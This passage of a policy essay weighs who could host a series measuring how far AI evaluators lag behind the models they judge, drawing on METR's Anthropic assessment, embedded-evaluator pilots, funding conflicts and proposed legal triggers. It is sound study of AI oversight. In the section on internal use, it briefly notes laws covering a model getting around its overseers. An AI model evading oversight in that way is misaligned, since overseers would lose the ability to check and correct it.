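The host needs technical skill, secure storage for held-out tasks and enough stability to last a decade. It should be free to publish results that companies or governments dislike, and its income should not depend on pleasing them. It also needs some access to unreleased models, though probably less than an organisation that assesses how dangerous those models are. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the finished model miss dangers that arise earlier in development. But a lag series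 mostly compares today's evaluators with older generators, which companies will usually have released already. Access would mainly help the host learn when companies first used each generator internally and test the judges they use internally.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. At that staffing, the study took a little under half the work in the invented budget for one update of a lag series. METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

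They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index, on which scores had recently grown 1.9 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. A year of progress at 1.9 times the old pace would previously have taken about 23 months, compared with 13 months at 1.1 times and 35 months at 2.9 times.

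Outsiders can't do much to narrow this range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

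Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026) asked the same day, in a letter with the same title, for a confidential copy by 11 December.

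METR has disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

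METR was therefore fairly free to publish its conclusions but much less free to publish the evidence. This would be a bigger problem for a lag series than for a risk assessment. Readers can learn something from METR's overall judgment that risks are low without seeing the data, but a lag of 10 months is hard to interpret if outsiders can't see the scores, try another threshold or check which generator the host matched with the evaluators.

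### The access agreements of autumn 2026

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. These terms look better than those of the acceleration assessment, but it is too early to tell how much more METR will be able to publish.

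A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the terms of its six-week pilot with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the pilot's access is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's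 board.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of the project's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

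Transluce's restriction on internal models would complicate a lag series, but the host could work around it. If the host tested a generator in January and the company released it in July, the host could add the model to the record in July and list January or earlier as the date when generators reached that level. The host's contract would have to allow this, because some companies will want to keep the earlier date secret.

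A harder problem is that the agreements are too short. OpenAI's pilots with Transluce and Apollo last weeks or months, while a lag series needs the same access for every edition. If a company could withdraw after a bad result, the series might lose data just when the results became interesting. The host should therefore be able to calculate its main figure without any company's permission, and treat private access as a useful extra. It should also list the companies that refused access, so readers know what is missing.

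### Who pays

METR runs on donations and does not take money from AI companies. It says it also can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. AISI is among its donors, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. However, AI companies give it large numbers of free *tokens*, the units in which they usually charge for the use of a model. A host that relied on free tokens would need money to buy them if a company stopped providing them.

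Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough even without company money. Some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees, as METR has disclosed. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic. That standard may be too strict for a field with so few qualified people, but the objection also applies to a lag series, because the host's staff would have to make many small judgments about disputed verdicts and suspected cheating.

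An assessor can also become a takeover target. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Even a failed offer could make a host's owners reluctant to annoy a possible buyer. A nonprofit has no shareholders who could profit from a sale, so this problem mainly affects commercial hosts.

Epoch AI has taken money from developers. Google DeepMind paid for the paper behind Epoch's index, and some of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch holds full rights to the index. DeepMind therefore can't stop Epoch from publishing a ranking in which Google does badly. Epoch could still be tempted to please a funder who might pay for its next project, but its public code and data make favouritism easier to detect.

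OpenAI's funding of Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark caused more trouble. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 but did not disclose the funding until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know that OpenAI was funding it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to critics on the forum LessWrong, admitting that Epoch should have been more open and explaining that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was withholding some material from OpenAI to check the results independently. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it that April. The model, the settings and the set of problems had all changed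 since December, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI had misused its access.

The host of a lag series could avoid most of this by refusing any contract that hides a funder or lets a funder see items in use. Taking no more than a fifth of the budget from any one funder would also help, because the host could then lose any one of them and still publish, perhaps with one field fewer.

### A developer as host

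A developer would have the best access, at least to its own models, and plenty of money and skill. Anthropic already keeps an internal version of Epoch's index and a record of how far AI has taken over the company's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027.

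An outside host would miss information in these records. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. Adding Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend.

But a developer also decides how to describe its results. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its report. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The public wording was defensible,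 but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to 2.

The temptation would be greater with a lag series, because a short lag makes a company's own oversight look good. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has a strong interest in how investors interpret a lag figure. A developer also can't keep test items secret from itself. It would be more useful supplying data, such as when it first used each model, than hosting the series.

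### Governments and international bodies

A government institute such as AISI does not need companies' money and can store secrets securely. AISI also has the technical skill, and has already published a figure for the lag between open and closed models. In an answer of 3 December, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister said that AISI continues to test the world's most capable models before companies deploy them.

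Unless the law requires companies to cooperate, a government host may still be refused access to models, just as a private one may. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing. A government host also answers to ministers, who may want good news about their own policies or prefer to spend the money on something else.

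An international body would depend less on any one government, but the history of the World Bank's *Doing Business* report suggests it could still face pressure from several. The report ranked about 190 economies on how easy their regulations made it to run a business. The bank paused it in 2020 after staff reported irregularities in the data, and ended it in September 2021. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and found that staff, under pressure from senior managers, had changed China's data in the 2018 edition, which raised China from 85th place to 78th. At the time, the bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. One of the managers disputed the findings.

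The World Bank had money, expertise and decades of experience, but it was ranking the countries that own it. A lag series would not have to rank countries, which should reduce pressure from governments. But its results could still affect the reputations of the companies whose judges it tested, and governments care about those companies. So an international host should keep its senior managers out of the scoring, in addition to fixing its rules in advance and publishing its data.

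### Lasting ten years

A popular record can end quickly. The website Papers with Code collected results from machine-learning papers into thousands of leaderboards until Meta, which had owned it since 2019, closed it in July 2025. The old results survived because anyone could download the data, but nobody had a duty to add new ones. A lag series could also lose its secret items if its host closed. The host should keep an encrypted copy with another organisation and agree in advance who would take over.

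A series can also decline while its host is doing well. METR warns that its capacity is limited and that it may skip some models. Its list of gaps in spring 2026 included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR tends to prioritize evaluations that inform risk assessments, which is sensible for METR, but a regular series may have to wait whenever something urgent comes up.

More money may not solve this. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026, for work including risk assessments, incident investigations and tests of monitoring systems. A lag series would cost much less at first. At an invented average of $100 an hour, the earlier budget of 2,400 hours comes to $240,000 per update. Two updates a year in three fields would cost $1.44 million a year, or $14.4 million over a decade. But if tasks grew longer as in the earlier example, each update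 would take 16,400 hours after a year and a half, and the annual cost would be nearly $10 million.

Skilled people may be scarcer than money. METR's staff list includes Jean-Stanislas Denain, who co-wrote the paper behind Epoch's index, and Josh Engels, who led the study of oversight as a contest. People who could run a lag series are in demand for other AI work, and a host that gave them the series as a side project would probably lose their attention within a few years. Hiring a small team to work only on the series would be safer.

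Secure storage also requires continuous work. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. METR still had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and others later probed its public systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either case.

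### How the hosts compare

The ratings below are rough judgments based on these examples and on what each kind of organisation usually does:

| Kind of host | Access | Freedom to publish | Independent money | Skill | Secure storage | Lasting a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit evaluator, such as METR | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
| Research institute, such as Epoch AI | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
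| University, such as Stanford | Poor | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Government institute, such as AISI | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
| Commercial tester, such as Artificial Analysis | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Developer, such as Anthropic | Good, for its own models | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor | Fair |
| International body, such as the World Bank | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |

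The criteria do not matter equally, so adding up the ratings would be misleading. Poor access would leave gaps in the series, but most of it could still go ahead with public models. If the host were not free to publish, readers could not trust even the parts it did publish.

METR gets only a fair rating for freedom to publish because its access to Anthropic's private data came with redactions. If METR measured the lag using public models alone, it would probably be as free to publish as Epoch. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so METR might be reluctant to risk those relationships. But its critical reviews of Anthropic suggest it is willing to take some risk.

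The rating for commercial testers reflects their usual business model more than any known misconduct. A company that sells test results or advice to AI developers has a reason not to offend them, and a company that sells its data may not want to publish all of it. Universities score better on both counts, and Stanford has produced nine editions of its AI Index. But universities often rely on students and short grants for the daily work, and Stanford's report takes most of its performance data from other sources.

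A nonprofit evaluator or an independent research institute seems the best choice. METR has more experience timing people and keeping tasks secret, while Epoch has more experience continuously updating a public record. Either would need a separate team and several years of guaranteed funding. A government institute would be a reasonable alternative if a law protected its right to publish.

### Dividing the work

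No single host is good at everything, so three organisations could split the job. One would write and store the tasks, another would run them, and a third would audit both. The organisation running the tests couldn't quietly replace an inconvenient task, and the one holding the tasks would have no results of its own to defend. Anyone who wanted to change a score, as happened with *Doing Business*, would need a second organisation's help or have to get the change past the auditor.

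The division would make each update more expensive. Here are some invented figures for one field:

| Extra job | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a tenth of the new outputs again | 10 outputs × 3 experts × 4 hours | 120 |
| Running one AI model again | 1 model × 80 hours | 80 |
| Checking the analysis | | 100 |
| Transferring items and agreeing on procedures | | 200 |
| Total | | 500 |

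This would add about 21% to the earlier budget of 2,400 hours. Coordination is the largest item, and it could easily take longer if the three bodies disagreed about a verdict or used incompatible software.

The delay seems tolerable. If the transfer took two weeks and the audit four, each edition would come out six weeks later. Even if evaluators stopped improving, the lag would grow by only about 1.4 months in that time, which is less than the three-month margin of error assumed earlier for a half-yearly series. A delay would matter more for correcting a faulty test, so each body should be able to publish a warning without waiting for the other two.

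Each additional body is also another place the items could leak from. The holder could reduce this risk by sending items only when a test is about to start and by giving the auditor a random sample instead of the whole set. But a small sample might miss mistakes. If 5% of the verdicts were wrong, an auditor who checked 10 of them would find no errors about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

The three bodies might also be less independent than they look. AISI funds METR and works with it, so AISI would be an awkward choice to audit a series that METR ran. Specialists also move between organisations. A national statistics office is outside this group and could check the sampling and calculations, but it would still need subject experts to check the verdicts.

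Two bodies are probably enough for a new series. A nonprofit evaluator or research institute could write, store and run the tests, while a university or statistics office audited them and kept the encrypted copy. The auditor should have its own funding and the right to publish without the host's approval. If the series later became important enough for people to put serious pressure on the host, a third body could take over the tasks.

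## How the series could inform policy

Officials could read a lag series for background, require developers to report it, or write a rule that obliges a company to act once the lag passes a certain length. The more directly a decision depends on the lag, the more an error in the measurement matters, as these invented cases show:

| Use | Example | Decision the lag would change | Effect of a wrong figure |
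|---|---|---|---|
| Informing officials | Unaided doctors' lag grows from 8 to 20 months, while doctors with AI help stay at 4 | Whether a health ministry pays for more reviewers or better tools | The ministry wastes some money |
| Reporting | A developer has to disclose which AI judge tested its model's legal work, and that judge's lag | How much expert review the release needs | Experts review too much or too little |
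| Trigger | AI judges' lag in programming passes 12 months | Whether AI judges may approve code alone | A company escapes an obligation, or faces one it shouldn't |

### How officials already use trend figures

The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write to inform governments, already describes AI progress by how long tasks take people, as METR does. Its February 2026 edition says AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, called the gap between the pace of AI progress and our ability to put effective safeguards in place a critical challenge, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). This gap is broader than the generator–evaluator gap because safeguards include much more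 than judging work, and Bengio did not quantify it.

The report is meant only to inform. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes on its page about the 2026 edition that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

AISI is part of a government, so its trend figures can reach decision-makers more directly. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that AISI's findings inform its daily work with AI companies and national security partners, and help companies make decisions about deployment. This doesn't show that any particular trend changed a decision. METR also has contact with officials through its technical assistance to the European AI Office.

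Information has little effect if the people who receive it can ignore it. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that AISI is not a regulator. Companies cooperate with it voluntarily, so they might not act when its safety assessment differs from their own.

### Where a lag could enter current rules

No current rule refers to a generator–evaluator lag, so every use suggested below is an inference from rules with other purposes.

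Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers under the Act began on 2 August 2026, as BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. The code asks developers of the most capable models to define measurable tiers of risk and to leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their tests. A company could widen that margin when the people or models scoring its tests have a long lag. The code also provides for someone to assure the board that risk management is adequate, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) makes a related proposal. An internal auditor could use the series to check whether the company relies on AI judges for work those judges can't assess.

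California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while enabling government to verify their claims. The approach has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A lag series could help officials verify those claims. If a company stated that an AI judge had checked its model's work, officials could look up how far that judge was behind the model.

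The lag may matter even more before release, when few outsiders can check a model's work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The paper also reports that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code all require plans for managing risks from internal use. SB 53 specifically includes the risk that a model gets around its overseers. A developer's plan could therefore state the lag for the judges it uses internally.

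Developers could also report a lag figure for training runs. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These runs reward a model for outputs that score well, so this documentation could reasonably include the lag of any judge or reward model that supplies the scores. OpenAI's guidelines are an early proposal with no legal force.

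Britain has no comparable law on frontier AI. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. AISI hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but does not want to mandate requirements. A standard way of reporting a lag could begin as best practice, with companies disclosing the evaluator, its two error rates and the version of the series.

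Countries would also need the same definition to compare lags. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of public institutes from nine countries and the EU completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July. The network could agree on a definition without any country having to pass a law.

### The American bills

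Members of Congress had three major frontier AI bills on the table in early December 2026, and none of them is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The last column here is inferred:

| Bill | What it provides | Possible use of a lag |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations verify models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Verifiers report the lag of the evaluators they used |
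| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | A longer lag means more expert review before approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside companies, and models must meet government standards | The lag helps set limits on growth or levels of human oversight |

The SAFE draft is the proposal most closely connected to a lag between generation and evaluation. It would let CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight." The draft does not tie the growth bounds to evaluators, but CAISI could use a lag series to set them, for example by forbidding generators' horizons from doubling faster than evaluators'.

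The lag would be slow to show whether such a limit was working. In the earlier example, generators start with an 8-hour horizon that doubles every 4 months, and evaluators start with a 2-hour horizon that doubles every 6. Suppose CAISI slows the generators to one doubling every 6 months from the start:

| | No limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Generator horizon ÷ evaluator horizon after one year | 8 | 4 |
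| Lag after one year | 12 months | 12 months |
| Generator horizon ÷ evaluator horizon after two years | 16 | 4 |
| Lag after two years | 16 months | 12 months |

After one year, evaluators have only just reached 8 hours, the generators' level when the limit began. The lag then depends on when generators first reached 8 hours, which the limit can't change. But the ratio of the two horizons responds to the limit at once. A regulator that watched only the lag might conclude after a year that the limit had failed, and lift or tighten it for no good reason.

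Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, generators' time horizons would double five times in those 18 months, becoming 32 times as long.

### Testing a 12-month trigger

Suppose a law requires companies to act when the lag exceeds 12 months, and the host publishes an estimate of 14 months with a 95% interval of 8 to 20. The estimate is above 12, so companies have to act. A law with a stricter trigger might require the bottom of the interval to exceed 12 months in two successive releases. With the same six-month margin, both estimates would have to be above 18 months, so companies would not have to act yet.

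If the errors follow a bell curve and we know nothing else about the lag, the true lag has about a 74% chance of exceeding 12 months. Acting is then worthwhile unless a false alarm would do nearly three times as much harm as a missed warning (0.74/0.26).

To compare the rules over time, suppose the host publishes every January and July, and the true lag is 10 months in January 2027. The second column of the table gives the chance of at least one false alarm in four releases if the lag stays at 10 months and the errors are independent. The other two columns ignore random error and give the date when each rule would take effect if the lag grew:

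| Rule | False alarm within four releases | Lag grows 2 months per release | Evaluators stop improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate above 12, once | 70% | January 2028 | July 2027 |
| Estimate above 12, twice in a row | 16% | July 2028 | January 2028 |
| Lower bound above 12, once | 2% | July 2029 | January 2028 |
| Lower bound above 12, twice in a row | Under 0.01% | January 2030 | July 2028 |

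The strictest rule would almost never give a false alarm, but it could take effect very late. If evaluators stopped improving, the lag would pass 12 months in March 2027. The rule would place no obligation on companies until July 2028, when the lag would be 28 months.

Requiring two estimates above 12 seems a better compromise. It cuts the chance of a false alarm from 70% to 16% and adds only six months of delay. The true chance is probably higher than 16%, though. The earlier plan for rotating test items would keep three-quarters of them from one release to the next, so the same faulty items could inflate both estimates.

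More precise measurements would reduce both problems. With a margin of three months instead of six, the simplest rule's chance of a false alarm would fall from 70% to 33%. If the lag grew slowly, the strictest rule would take effect in January 2029 instead of January 2030. Halving the margin takes about four times as many verdicts, assuming sampling is the only source of error.

The right rule also depends on what it requires companies to do. Suppose they must have experts check 20% of an AI judge's approvals instead of 5%. At 24 minutes each, the extra checks add 60 hours of work per 1,000 approvals, so a few false alarms would be tolerable. Stopping a release costs far more and would justify waiting for stronger evidence. One law could require extra checks after two estimates above 12 and a halt only after the lower bound passes 12.

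### The dispute over triggers

The main argument for a trigger is that it settles the response before a company has a finished model to sell or a minister has a reason to wait. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups argued that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards. They called for standards that government sets and enforces, but did not propose a lag or any other specific number.

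AI companies already use thresholds in their own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies. Every policy in METR's original 2024 study used capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help develop biological weapons. These thresholds mostly concern what generators can do, and a lag trigger would add a condition on whether anyone can judge their output.

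One objection is that companies would try to keep the published lag just under 12 months, for instance by influencing which outputs evaluators see. Rules based on size have an advantage here because auditors can check revenue and computing power much more easily than a lag. An earlier House draft, for example, applied roughly to companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in annual revenue, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. However, neither measure shows whether evaluators can keep up.

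Another objection is that a limit of 12 months is falsely precise. With the earlier figures, requiring 95% accuracy instead of 75% would raise the estimate from 14 months to 27. The testing budget matters too, because AISI has found that letting AI agents use more computing power changes both their measured ability and how fast the frontier seems to move. A law would have to fix the required accuracy and the testing budget in its text, or name someone who may change them.

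A month of lag also matters more when AI is improving faster. When generators' horizons doubled every seven months, a 12-month lag meant that generators' horizons were about 3.3 times as long as evaluators'. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag means they are ten times as long. A trigger fixed in months would allow a larger gap as progress sped up, so it may be safer to limit the ratio between the two horizons as well.

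A badly worded trigger could even weaken existing powers. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses similar numbers to define catastrophic risk, but its definition determines what companies must assess and report.

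*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the company's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. A lag trigger could have the same flaw. If regulators could act only when the lag exceeded 12 months, a company facing an estimate of 14 months could argue that the true figure might be 8. The law should therefore require regulators to act above the threshold and still allow them to act below it.

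Someone also has to choose the threshold. The Commons committee lists missing risk thresholds among ten gaps in Britain's framework, and says a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable. It also wants more flexible regulation. Both aims can be met if Parliament requires a threshold and a regulator reviews the number every year or two. The host should only measure the lag, because a host that also chose the threshold would have a stake in whether companies crossed it.

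The threshold and method should be public. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79* reports that the White House has a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but is not releasing it. There may be good security reasons to hide test items, but if the threshold and method were secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials were applying them consistently.

Lawmakers can also write a rule before anyone can apply it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a draft federal bill for relying on evaluation methods, metrics and certified assessors that did not yet exist. Its main objection was that the bill could displace state laws before the federal replacement worked. A lag trigger enacted now could not be applied either, because nobody has published an evaluator horizon.

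It seems sensible to use the first few releases only to inform officials, then to require reporting, and to add policy triggers once the host has shown that its estimates are stable. Waiting also has drawbacks, and developers shouldn't benefit from missing data. Until the series is ready, regulators could require expert review in high-risk fields where nobody has measured how well evaluators perform.

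### When a small average hides a dangerous field

A trigger based on the average lag could miss the field that matters most. Suppose AI judges have these lags:

| Field | Lag |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3 months |
| Programming | 4 months |
| Finance | 9 months |
| Law | 10 months |
| Biology | 24 months |
| Average | 10 months |

The average lag is below the limit of 12, so nothing happens, although the lag in biology is twice the limit. Mathematics and programming pull the average down, and adding more fields that are easy to check would lower it further without making biology any safer.

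Publishing every field separately and applying the trigger to each would solve the problem in the table, but it would create more chances for a false alarm. If all five fields had a true lag of 10 months and a margin of six months, the chance that at least one estimate would exceed 12 months in a given release would be 77%. Requiring the same field to exceed 12 months twice in a row would reduce this to 29% for any two successive releases. Separate figures would also cost more, because each field needs its own tasks, experts and ground truth.

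The host could publish results for every field it has the resources to measure, while lawmakers attach triggers only to fields where an undetected mistake could do severe harm. Each of these fields would need its own limit, since work in some fields is harder to check. In biology, the host would probably have to keep its riskiest tasks secret, as AISI does. It could still publish the lag, its interval and the number of verdicts it is based on, and let an auditor with security clearance check the rest.
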